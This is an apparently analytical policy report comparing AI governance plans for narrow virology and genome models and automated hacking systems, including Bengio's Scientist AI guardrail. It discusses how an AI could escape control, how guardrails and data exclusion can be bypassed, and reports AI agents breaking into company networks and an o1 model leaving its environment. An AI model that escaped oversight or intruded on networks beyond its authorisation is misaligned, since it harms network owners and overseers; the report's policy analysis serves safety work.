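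LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The 2025 plan allowed for an early version adapted from an existing language model, followed by a system trained from scratch. The early version would be quicker to build, but the 2026 safety argument is about a system that does not start from an existing language model, so it would not automatically apply to the early version.

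### Choosing what a narrow system knows

Scientist AI is general, but Bengio and colleagues also see a place for narrow systems, because most research concerns one field and a specialised model can outperform a general one there. They suggest using a general Scientist AI to write training examples about a chosen subject, then training a narrow model on them. The narrow model would gain some of the general model's ability but know only about the relevant science.

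Bengio and colleagues advise developers of narrow models to avoid areas of expertise that could help a model escape human control, such as persuasion and hacking. They argue that developers could then have strong assurances that the model can't escape by itself, even if it is superhuman in its own field.

They are more cautious about narrow agents, such as self-driving cars and robots that run drug experiments. They say developers can't eliminate the risks of agency, but might operate such systems safely if the systems are too limited to escape. Developers could also restrict an agent's actions to its own field, so that the software driving a car can only drive, and add Scientist AI as a guardrail. They still worry that agents with different skills might work together against people, or that a narrow agent might build a more capable version of itself.

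All this is sensible advice about escape, but as a test of whether a narrow system is safe to build, it leaves out what the user might do with it. The virology model passes because virology involves neither persuasion nor hacking, although the model's knowledge could help someone cause a pandemic. The armed drone also passes if its software can only fly and recognise targets. The hacking system fails, but only because its skills might help it escape from its owner. The result would be the same whether or not the owner planned to attack a hospital.

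Developers could add a second criterion and avoid subjects that would help a person cause mass harm. This would not affect a program that reads X-rays, but it would rule out an expert virology model, even for people who want to develop vaccines. A developer who thought the benefits of such a model worth having would instead need to control who uses it.

The training method could also make dangerous specialist models easier to produce. Once a general Scientist AI existed, someone with access to it could ask for thousands of training examples on a dangerous subject and train a small model on them. Aguirre's reporting rules could still cover the small model, but a rule that counted only the final training run probably would not.

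### What stops a malicious user

Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI to prevent accidental loss of control, and say that preventing misuse will take further measures. They describe two ways a user could turn the system to harmful ends.

The simpler way to misuse a Scientist AI is to ask it for help. The proposal's examples include designing biological weapons, improving explosives and writing propaganda to influence an election. None of these requires the system to have goals of its own. Its honesty might even make it more useful to a criminal, who could ask which of several plans was most likely to succeed and get a well-calibrated answer.

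A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds back the result. The combined system would then have a goal, even though Scientist AI itself would not. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents no longer holds in this case, because a few lines of code can replace the person who was supposed to read the plan.

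Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to judge whether a question or its answer is too dangerous. This should stop many careless or obvious attempts at misuse, but how well it works depends on what information the guardrail has about the person asking. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may type the same question, and a guardrail given only the question must treat them alike. Any limit strict enough to block the terrorist would then also block the researcher.

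The guardrail in the 2026 design is also separate from the predictor, which would answer honestly while other code decided whether to release the answer. This separation makes the system easier to inspect, but anyone who obtained the predictor without the other code could ask it anything and get an answer. Aguirre's assumption that users will remove whatever safeguards they can seems right here, so a developer would have to keep the predictor on secure computers and never publish it. Bengio and colleagues mention security measures around the system's use but don't specify them.

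The guardrail could be difficult to protect because Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A guardrail for an expert virology model would need close to expert knowledge of virology to identify dangerous answers. Adding it would therefore create a second system with the same dangerous knowledge, and a thief would need to steal only one of them.

### Who sets the limit, and who must obey it

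The formula can't be applied until someone chooses the harmful event H and the limit α. The 2025 paper refers to a threshold set in advance according to "our risk tolerances", but doesn't say whose tolerances these are. The 2026 paper says that people should define the harm, and leaves the system's designers to choose both the event and the acceptable level of risk. It calls the choice of event an important and very difficult question and doesn't try to resolve it.

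Designers might choose very different harms for a guardrail to block. The paper's examples are an AI that escapes oversight, an excessive concentration of resources or influence, and severe mental illness among a chatbot's users. If a company adopted only the first, its guardrail might do nothing about a user's plan to poison a city. A careful company might cover both escape and poisoning, then raise the limit on acceptable risk after customers complained about refusals. Their complaints would be reasonable if the limit was blocking useful research, but raising it would also put other people at risk.

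Be Giant presents LawZero's work as a way to give control of AI to the people who use and deploy it, instead of the few companies that build it. That would help a hospital that doesn't trust its supplier's safeguards, but it would work poorly for a hacking system owned by a criminal gang, because the gang would decide what limits to put on its attacks.

Bengio and colleagues say technical measures alone won't be enough, and call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. They don't say which law would require a guardrail, which systems it would cover, who would check the limit or what would happen to a developer who left the guardrail out. The 2026 paper doesn't specify these things either. These omissions are understandable in technical research, but a voluntary guardrail will mostly restrain developers who already want to be careful.

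Some of the legal plans could supply what is missing. Under Aguirre's middle tier, national authorities decide how much risk of major harm to allow. They could also name the harmful events, set the limit, and require a guardrail as part of the developer's safety case. Safety cases under ControlAI's rule on dangerous capabilities could also include a guardrail. Regulators would still have to find small developers who never applied for approval.

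The same plans might also prevent anyone from building a guardrail strong enough for the most capable AI. Such a guardrail would be general and extremely intelligent, so it could be illegal under ControlAI's ban on superintelligence and the Sanders and Casar bill, even though it would have no goals. The draft treaty's compute ceiling would probably block it too, because its exceptions are for specialised systems.

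Aguirre's plan is more permissive toward a system that only answers questions, because such a system lacks autonomy. But this doesn't apply if someone could easily make the system autonomous, and Bengio and colleagues warn that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A regulator who took their warning seriously might put Scientist AI in the same tier as the agents it is supposed to guard.

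## Biology: how each proposal treats a narrow virology or genome model

Aguirre, Miotti and Bengio all warn that AI could help people make biological weapons, but none has written a full rule for specialised biology models. Aguirre covers such models in a footnote, Miotti in a spoken example, and Bengio mostly in passages about other dangers. Applied to the virology model, their plans range from a criminal ban to no requirement at all. The result often depends on factors that have little to do with the danger, such as whether the model was trained on text or DNA.

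### What biological models do

A genome model learns by predicting the next chemical letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. After enough training, the genome model can estimate which sequences would work in a living cell and which changes would break them.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, released Evo 2, one of the largest genome models, in February 2025. It built the model with Nvidia and several universities, trained it on genomes from across the tree of life, and let anyone download it. Evo 2 might be useful in cancer medicine, where doctors often can't tell whether a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, is harmful. In the developers' tests, it separated harmful mutations from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy, without being trained specifically for that task.

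Evo 2 is narrow in the ordinary sense, since it can't hold a conversation, plan a business or try to evade its operators' control. It is harder to classify under Aguirre's test, where the signs of generality are a wide scope and abilities the system wasn't trained for, like the BRCA1 result. Evo 2 is as narrow as AlphaFold if "scope" means the number of subjects a system covers, but it could count as general if "scope" means the number of tasks, which would move it up a tier.

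The virology model in the test case answers questions in words, so it would learn mainly from papers, textbooks and laboratory records. General chatbots can already do much of what it would do. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists with access to the internet averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts. The test measures advice, not the ability to carry out laboratory work. The leading models have improved a great deal since the test was published.

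A specialised virology model can still add to the danger, because developers of biological models often publish them for anyone to download. The companies behind the leading chatbots mostly run them on their own computers, where they can refuse requests and close suspicious accounts. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes work by a team at RAND, an American research organisation, and identifies open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes, as a greater concern.

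The RAND team has also explored how AI agents could let people with less expertise use advances in biology. That would weaken the protection a model's narrowness offers. A genome model is hard for an amateur to use, but a general agent might operate it for them.

### Evidence on hazards and safeguards

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) argued for governing biological models when they were still fairly crude. It described their output as a blurry image of a new bacterial genome, and said the output was limited by the available data and needed laboratory testing. It expected faster progress as investment grew.

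Progress came quickly. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and new ones might help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Because only about 5% of the designs worked, the project still needed a laboratory and skilled staff to test them. Even so, producing working genomes was a substantial advance.

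Evo 2's developers tried to prevent misuse by excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. The model did badly on those viruses, and its predictions about mutations in human viruses were close to guesswork. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 less useful to researchers looking for treatments for those viruses.

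The protection from data exclusion may not last. In November 2025, James Black and colleagues reported that further training restored some of the missing ability to a smaller version of Evo 2. Because the model is public, its developers can't stop anyone from retraining it. Data exclusion is therefore a good safeguard against casual users but a weaker one against skilled and determined users.

Another safeguard applies after the AI has finished its work, because a genetic design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies, and many of these check the orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft reported in *Science* on a test of these checks. The team used AI protein-design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through the screening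 programs. It made none of the proteins.

The programs missed many of the altered versions. The team shared the problem with the suppliers, and the programs were updated several times before the findings were published. They then caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is encouraging, but it helps only where a company screens its orders. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that screening is not mandatory across the whole private market in the United States and that safeguards on frontier AI models are mostly voluntary.

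DNA screening has a practical advantage over most of the AI rules because it works the same way whether the customer used a large general model, a small narrow one or no AI at all. Neither Aguirre's tiers nor ControlAI's licences cover companies that sell DNA, so a government that adopted either plan would need a separate law for those companies.

### The training compute of a genome model

Evo 2 also shows how the compute thresholds would treat a real biological model. Its full version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them a single letter of DNA. The usual formula, C ≈ 6ND, gives

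C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Both FLOP figures are approximate because the formula is meant for ordinary language models, and Evo 2 has a somewhat different design.

The most relevant threshold for these models comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the government on certain powerful models. The reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP for most models, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

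| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Full Evo 2 | Smaller Evo 2 | Model the size of AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's reporting rule, ControlAI's training licence, the Sanders and Casar bill's pause | 10^25 | Below | Below | Below |
| Draft treaty's ban | 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| 2023 order's line for biological models | 10^23 | Above | Almost exactly on the line | Below |
| Draft treaty's line for approval and monitoring | 10^22 | Above | Above | Below |

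The full Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the compute that would trigger the rules at 10^25 FLOP. The treaty would ban it, but only because of its size. The ban would probably be effective at this scale, because training the full Evo 2 on the 16 H100 chips that the treaty lets people keep outside monitored facilities would take about nine years, assuming the chips run at half their maximum speed. A patient developer could train the smaller version in secret on the same chips in about five months.

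The 2023 order was the only one of these rules with a threshold based on subject matter. This was an improvement, and it shows that a government can write such a rule in a single line. But the order required reports without requiring permission. It also applied to companies, although Evo 2 came from a nonprofit and universities produce many biological models.

Because the order defined biological models by their use of sequence data, a virology model trained on papers and laboratory notes would not have counted as one, and its developer would have had to report it only above 10^26 FLOP. The order's lower threshold for biological models would therefore have covered a genome model with little information about human viruses, but not a model that could give expert-level advice on them.

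### Aguirre's exception for virology

The virology model is passive and has only one strong property, so it falls in RT-1, the tier with no requirements before training and perhaps none before deployment. Aguirre recognises the problem in a footnote. The tiers depend on general capability, but he says some especially risky uses should trigger more scrutiny, such as an expert virology system, which "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". He adds that the former executive order had some of this structure for biological capabilities.

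This is the clearest statement in any of the main proposals that a narrow system can be too dangerous for the lighter rules. It is hard to apply, though, because Aguirre doesn't define "expert" or "virology". An "expert" system might be one that outscores virologists on a test, which o3 did in 2025, or one that can guide a beginner through a real project. A "virology" system might be a question-answering model, a genome model or a hospital program that forecasts which strain of flu will spread. The reference to risky "use cases" is also awkward, because a developer can honestly register a model for vaccine research when the danger comes from a use that nobody registers.

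The footnote gives virology only as an example and lists no other fields, so a regulator would have to decide whether the exception extends to bacteria, toxins, chemical weapons or hacking. Developers would struggle to know in advance which rules applied to them, and a company with good lawyers could dispute every case.

The lack of a procedure for moving a model to a higher tier may matter most, because RT-1 developers don't have to register and a regulator might not learn that a virology model existed in time to move it up. Aguirre also doesn't specify which higher tier he has in mind. In RT-2, the regulator could not refuse permission to train. RT-3 adds approval before training and robustness to malicious use, which a virology model most needs, but its requirements for human values and a kill switch make little sense for a program that only answers questions. A sensible rule would keep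 only the parts of RT-3 that deal with misuse.

The Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organisation, had already published a better starting point for the definition. Its *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) sorted systems partly by the harm they could do. The second level covered systems showing early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions that were too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's results. Developers at that level would have to register, and national authorities would audit their systems. The third level covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with the risk without AI.

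An expert virology model would plausibly reach the third level, however narrow it was. The comparison with a search engine is also useful because it focuses on how much the system adds to what a malicious person could already do. Measuring that takes more work than counting properties, since evaluators may have to compare people who use the system with people who don't. That work would be reasonable for the few models in dangerous fields, but not for every program that reads X-rays.

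Regulators could base the list of fields on American policy for biological research, which already identifies the pathogens and types of experiment that need extra oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommends banning AI training on the most dangerous dual-use research of concern, which is life sciences research that people could readily misapply to cause serious harm. It also recommends restricting the use of such research to train narrow systems.

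A rule about training data has two advantages over Aguirre's tiers. It applies before anyone has built a dangerous model, and it covers models of any size. But it is harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check a small laboratory's files, and nobody can withdraw research that is already on the internet. Some biosecurity researchers therefore focus on new pathogen data. They would sort it into levels, apply technical restrictions suited to each level's risk, and leave most biological data open.

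The remaining piece, a duty to report, could be based on the 2023 order. If the definition of biological models were broader and the duty applied to universities as well as companies, regulators would at least know whom to ask for a safety case.

Aguirre would have good reason to keep the exception small. He promises that humanity can have most of the benefits of AI without AGI, and for medicine he advises society to "give the biologists, medical researchers, and chemists powerful tools". Putting every biological model in a high tier would break that promise. He could keep it by restricting only a short list of dangerous subjects, because most of biology has nothing to do with making a virus spread.

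### Biological weapons as a capability of concern

ControlAI's rule on "unbounded" AI covers the expert virology model if help with biological weapons is a capability of concern, as Miotti suggested on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. But ControlAI's briefs for Britain and the United States never mention biology. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which sets out ControlAI's campaign to persuade national governments, gives only automated AI research and hacking as examples of dangerous capabilities. A safety board that relied on these documents could easily leave biological weapons off its list.

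The American brief also states one rule backwards. It would forbid AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", when ControlAI wants to forbid them unless one can be made. The British version states the rule correctly. The mistake probably has no legal effect in a campaign paper, but it would matter if somebody copied it into a bill.

If the board did list biological weapons, the rule would treat different biological models sensibly. Evo 2's developers left out viruses, much as Miotti's imagined developer left out chemistry, and could offer the model's near-random predictions as evidence. The developer of the expert virology model would have no such evidence and would need to control who uses the model.

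The board would then need to decide whether a safety case covers only the model as released, or also the versions that other people could make from it. This choice makes little difference for a model kept on a company's own computers. For a public model such as Evo 2, it could determine whether the safety case succeeds, because further training can restore some of the ability that the released model lacks.

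Miotti's comments on the spread of AI suggest strict treatment of a narrow virology model. He told the podcast that sufficiently dangerous systems can't be available to eight billion people, because some are terrorists or want to hurt others. He also argued that if such systems spread now, much more intrusive government surveillance will be the only way to stay safe later. This is a good argument for keeping an expert virology model off the internet, whatever the model's size. But the measures he was describing belong to a later phase of the plan.

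ControlAI's American brief would give the regulator its own staff to study threats and trends in AI. They could help sooner by reading new biology papers, noticing a worrying model and asking its developers for a safety case. That would be more reliable than waiting for a university laboratory to realise that an AI law applied to it.

### Medical exemptions and the bans

The draft treaty would not restrict a small virology model, but a new genome model the size of the full Evo 2 would be illegal unless the Coalition Technical Body authorised it under the exception for narrow safety or medical purposes. Such a model would have a strong claim to the exception, because Evo 2 can predict which BRCA1 mutations are likely to cause disease.

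That exception is humane, but almost any biological model has a medical purpose, so the exception favours the field where narrow models most need careful examination. The treaty's inspectors would need to include biologists who can judge how someone might misuse the finished model, and they would need a separate standard for refusing it on those grounds.

Scher and colleagues argue that halting progress towards superintelligence would also be an effective way to reduce misuse of powerful AI. This is fairly convincing for general chatbots, because if their successors would give much better advice on viruses, a halt would prevent that improvement. It is much less convincing for specialised biological models, which could keep improving below the treaty's thresholds. Under the treaty, people could also keep using the public version of Evo 2.

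The Sanders and Casar bill, read literally, bans the virology model because it gives "uplift" to weapon designers. How the bill applies to genome models is less clear. Evo 2's developers could argue that a model that can only guess about human viruses gives no uplift. A laboratory that included those viruses in its training data to design better vaccines could not make that argument, and it could not apply for permission under the precursor ban. Of all the plans, this one would do the most to prevent a dangerous model from being built in the United States, but also the most damage to vaccine research.

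### Vaccines and the speed of an attack

Bengio and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI that has escaped human control may be able to attack faster than society can respond. It could secretly prepare a contagious and deadly virus and then release it. Even with help from friendly superintelligent systems, society might need months or years to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Designing the vaccine might not be the slow part, because clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time.

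The same reasoning applies to a person who used a virology model to prepare an attack. They would have the same head start, and the trials would take just as long. Better AI for vaccine designers would still be worth having, but it can't fully make up for better AI for attackers. The same delay weakens any rule that takes effect after the harm, such as liability.

Other defences can work before a vaccine is ready. *Vision into Action* recommends investment in protective equipment, new medical treatments and ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air. Masks and ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne diseases, so governments can stockpile them before anyone knows what the next virus will be. These defences could shrink the head start, but it exists now, and regulators have to decide about virology models before the defences are in place.

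Scientist AI would do little to restrict the human user in this situation, but Bengio and colleagues propose one relevant safeguard. A program in the system would suggest informative experiments, and a guardrail would remove dangerous or unethical suggestions. This could stop an honest scientist from running a risky experiment by accident. A dishonest scientist could ignore the suggestions or ask about an experiment chosen in advance. Only the guardrail on answers and any limits the operator had placed on access would then restrict them.

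They also cite the use of the precautionary principle in gain-of-function research as one precedent for their caution about superintelligence. This research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The principle calls for care when a possible harm is very severe and its probability is unknown. The principle applies to an expert virology model at least as well as to superintelligence, and more directly, because the model could advise on the same experiments that prompted the caution.

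The main argument against such caution is that it would hold back medicine. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) discusses a report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. In the report, the Academies oppose blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks and favour an "if-then" approach, in which governments watch for particular developments and respond when they occur.

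This approach would spare most biological research, and it suits a field where capabilities are changing quickly. Its success depends on what triggers a restriction. A new dataset or a test result can leave regulators time to restrict a model, but an outbreak can't, because of the delay that Bengio and colleagues describe. Regulators would also need to be able to enforce the restriction, which is difficult once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

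Managed access could reduce the conflict between safety and research. A researcher interviewed by Axios wants large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists get the data most open to misuse. Wittmann's team did something similar with its screening study, giving the sensitive material to an international biosafety organisation that checks people who ask to see it.

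Giving different users different levels of access is probably the best available answer for the virology model. Governments have already outlawed biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, so the practical question is who may use a model that could help make one. A vaccine laboratory could have full access, a student might get answers on safer topics, and an anonymous user would get neither. The system would still make mistakes. It could shut out good scientists who lack the backing of a famous university, and a properly approved scientist could turn out to be an attacker.

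Someone would also have to check who uses a narrow virology model. ControlAI's customer checks at data centres cover the people who train or run a model, but not the people who ask it questions. Aguirre suggests tiered access based on risk as a way to counter concentrated power, but doesn't apply it to the virology system in his footnote. A regulator could do so by requiring the model's safety case to state who may use it, how the developer will confirm their identity, and what happens when someone asks for help that no vaccine project would need.

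## Cyber: how each proposal treats automated hacking systems

Several plans include a rule or a warning about hacking, because an AI system could use it to escape human control. But the distinction between narrow and general AI is less useful here than in biology, because the best automated hackers of 2026 are general models. The rules also have to allow defenders to break into their own networks, which they often do to find weaknesses.

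### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

Almost every large program contains mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash the program, read its data or take it over. Automated systems can find such flaws by reading the code or by running the program on many unusual inputs. Some systems can also exploit a flaw, which means using it to make the program do something its owner didn't intend. Others repair the flaw by rewriting the code.

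Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. Defenders also want proof that a flaw is real, because false alarms waste programmers' time. The usual proof is an input that makes the program misbehave, and an attacker could start building an attack from the same input. A developer therefore can't build a flaw-finding system that is useful only to people who mean to fix the flaws.

Defenders have one large advantage over vaccine makers, since they can send a repair to millions of computers within hours. But the repair protects only the computers that install it, so better AI for defenders won't help a hospital that delays its updates. According to a paper publicised by the University of Surrey, the attack campaigns documented so far exploited unpatched systems and default credentials, meaning logins left unchanged since installation.

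### The DARPA contest

The best public evidence on specialised systems comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American defence department's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition to date for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 projects based on real open-source software, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

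The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. These are combined totals for all the teams, so they don't show how well any one system did. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

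The scoring favoured defence, with up to six points for a working patch and at most two for proof of a flaw. The systems still found more flaws than they fixed, and an attacker could use the unfixed ones.

DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become public. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems remained largely unusable outside the original teams because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted the winning system, Atlantis, to run elsewhere, and it discovered 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. This work gave defenders a good tool, but it also shows that being hard to run keeps a published system out of use only until a competent team adapts it.

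After the contest, the finalists kept looking for flaws in important open-source software, and DARPA paid for results. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Tests on whole networks

The contest measured work on code. Evaluators measure break-ins with cyber ranges, simulated networks where a system has to complete a long chain of steps. The table gives results from 2026.

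| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
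| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, this range has no deliberately planted way in, and it took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

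The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy if they managed to remove the safeguards, rather than what an ordinary customer can do.

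AI models have become better at hacking very quickly. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in attacks on a simulated company network to completing more than half of the steps, for about £65 an attempt. By December, two models could complete the attack on a hardened network in every run they finished.

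Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. NIST, the American standards agency, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that recent open-weight models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the current gap held, people could download a model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks by the middle of 2027. However, the institute cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made during 2026.

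### A mostly general ability

None of the models in the table is narrow, so an exemption for narrow AI would not apply to them. They also write essays, analyse contracts and build websites, and their hacking ability comes in large part from their general skill with code.

The contest finalists depend on general language models, though they look narrower because each does little except find and repair flaws. Zhang and colleagues describe a wide range of designs. RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, lets the language models work as independently as possible. BugBuster, from an academic team, relies mainly on conventional testing tools and gives the models supporting jobs such as writing test inputs. The company Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models for its system, Buttercup, which came second, because it believed cheaper ones are enough once experts have divided the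 problem into small parts.

Buttercup's result complicates any plan that relies on restricting the largest models. A specialised system built on a mid-tier model can still be strong at finding flaws if its builders put enough expertise into the surrounding software.

Companies have nevertheless treated hacking as a danger of their general models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability and released it more widely, with safeguards. Both companies recognised the danger without a law about narrow systems. But a company can reverse a voluntary restriction, and the American government's framework for testing hacking ability is also voluntary, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching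 rogue AI agents*.

The year's worst incidents also involved general models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also broke into the technology firm Modal Labs. Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models given internet access by mistake had attacked three companies.

Restricting access to models makes defenders' work harder, especially abroad. The University of Surrey's paper warns that one foreign government could end up controlling both a country's main supply of frontier models and its fallback. A British hospital might then be unable to get the model that would have found a security flaw in its records system.

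An exemption for narrow systems therefore matters less in cyber than in biology, where genome models can do things that chatbots can't. It could come to matter more in cyber, because Aguirre notes that the cost of running large models already leads developers to distil them into smaller, specialised ones. A model distilled for hacking could keep much of the dangerous skill, lose most of its other abilities, and run on cheap hardware.

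### A higher tier and an uncertain exemption

The specialised hacking system belongs in RT-2, where its developer needs an approved safety case before deployment. This is a much better result than Aguirre's tiers give for the virology model. But the system is in RT-2 because it is autonomous, and a model that only pointed out flaws to a human attacker would drop to RT-1.

The safe harbour for narrow systems requires a system to be both designed and trained for its limited tasks, so it might not cover a system like Atlantis, which was designed to find flaws but contains language models trained for a very wide range of tasks. An auditor who applied this wording strictly could refuse the exemption and might also classify the whole system as general. The general classification would put the system in RT-3, where the developer must show robustness to malicious use.

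If the system lost the exemption, the company providing the underlying model could share the strict liability. This would help because that company can see the requests passing through its servers and close suspicious accounts. A hacking model trained from scratch on code and security data would still qualify as narrow, and no upstream provider would be monitoring its use.

Aguirre's accounting rules count all the computation behind an output, so splitting a hacking system into a small specialised program and a large rented model would not keep it below the reporting threshold.

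The footnote that would forbid "intrinsically dangerous" AI comes closer to covering hacking than virology, but it probably doesn't cover the test system. The system doesn't copy itself or evolve, as a computer worm might, and it enters other people's networks rather than escaping from its own. The ban on deliberately malicious AI could still apply, but the hospital and the criminal gang may be running identical software.

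If "malicious" refers to the developer's purpose, the ban covers a system built for extortion but not an identical system built for security testing and later stolen. Purpose is hard to infer from code, though a regulator could look at whom the developer sells to and whether the system checks for permission before it starts. Such a ban would not address the misuse of legitimate tools, but it would still be worth having because it would let prosecutors act against a seller before any customer had attacked a hospital.

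A defensive tool would face the same RT-2 requirements as the gang's tool. A security company could probably accept registration, a safety case and audits, since its customers already expect it to be careful. Open publication would be much harder. DARPA's release of the contest systems might have needed consent from the authorities of every country where people could use them, which in practice would have prevented it.

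For defense, Aguirre proposes a national effort to make software verifiably secure. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input, such as never reading another program's memory. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of inputs, so it can miss one that breaks the program. Aguirre says formal verification works today for quite short programs and simple properties, and hopes that AI will extend it to much larger programs and rewrite existing software to meet the standard.

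Provably secure software is the most useful response to hacking in any of the plans. It resists a general model, a narrow one and a human criminal equally well, so nobody has to decide which kind of attacker to regulate. However, a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. Adoption would also be slow, because hospitals would have to replace equipment that they now keep for decades. Until then, they would depend on tools that find and patch flaws.

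### Does an authorised break-in count as breakout?

ControlAI's rule against environmental breakout is the only rule in the main plans that is directly about AI entering other networks. The word "authorisation" in the rule is ambiguous, because authorisation for a break-in might come from either the operator who sends the system or the owner of the network it enters.

A hospital that tests its own network is both the system's operator and the network's owner. It can designate the whole network as the system's environment, and the system never leaves it. If the hospital hires a security firm instead, the firm's system enters an external network with the owner's consent. When a criminal gang uses its system to attack the hospital, the system also has its operator's permission and does what the operator wants. If the operator's permission were enough, the gang's attack would not count as a breakout.

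The rule seems to have been written for a system that acts against its operator's wishes, like the o1 model that left its broken puzzle. On that reading, a hacking system that follows a criminal's instructions would comply with the rule. ControlAI avoids this result by letting the regulator forbid access "even with authorisation" if the degree or scope of that access is unsafe by design. A regulator could decide that a system built to break into any hospital's computers in the country is unsafe.

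But that power depends entirely on the regulator's judgement, and the regulator could use it against the security firm as easily as against the gang. A clearer rule would require permission from the network's owner. Computer crime law already works roughly this way for people. ControlAI could extend the requirement to the design stage by having developers build systems that won't start without proof of the owner's consent.

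The stricter wording in ControlAI's brief for national governments would ban AI that is even *able* to break out. This would cover every competent hacking system, as well as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, at least with their safeguards off. If Britain's AI Security Institute became the regulator, as the brief proposes, it could have to decide whether to ban the models that passed the Zero Energy test it ran.

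The regulator would first have to decide whether to judge a model with its safeguards on. For a model that stays on its developer's computers, the safeguards are part of the product, and testers could try to defeat them. For an open-weight model, the regulator should test the version without safeguards, because users can remove them.

Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that a developer who discovers that a system can break out should remove the ability or constrain it, and that if neither is possible, the system "shouldn't be around". This is good advice for a chatbot, which doesn't need to break into anything, but a hacking system needs that ability to do its job, so its developer can only constrain it. The developer could keep the system on its own servers and limit each customer to networks that the customer has proved it owns. This would work well unless someone published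 or stole the system.

Defenders could avoid much of the trouble by using systems that find and repair flaws in code without entering networks. The contest finalists worked on copies of software that the organisers gave them, so they could probably comply with the breakout rule. A hospital could still have flaws in its software repaired, but it would lose a realistic test of its defences. The rule would not stop a criminal from using the same kind of system to find a flaw and then breaking in by hand.

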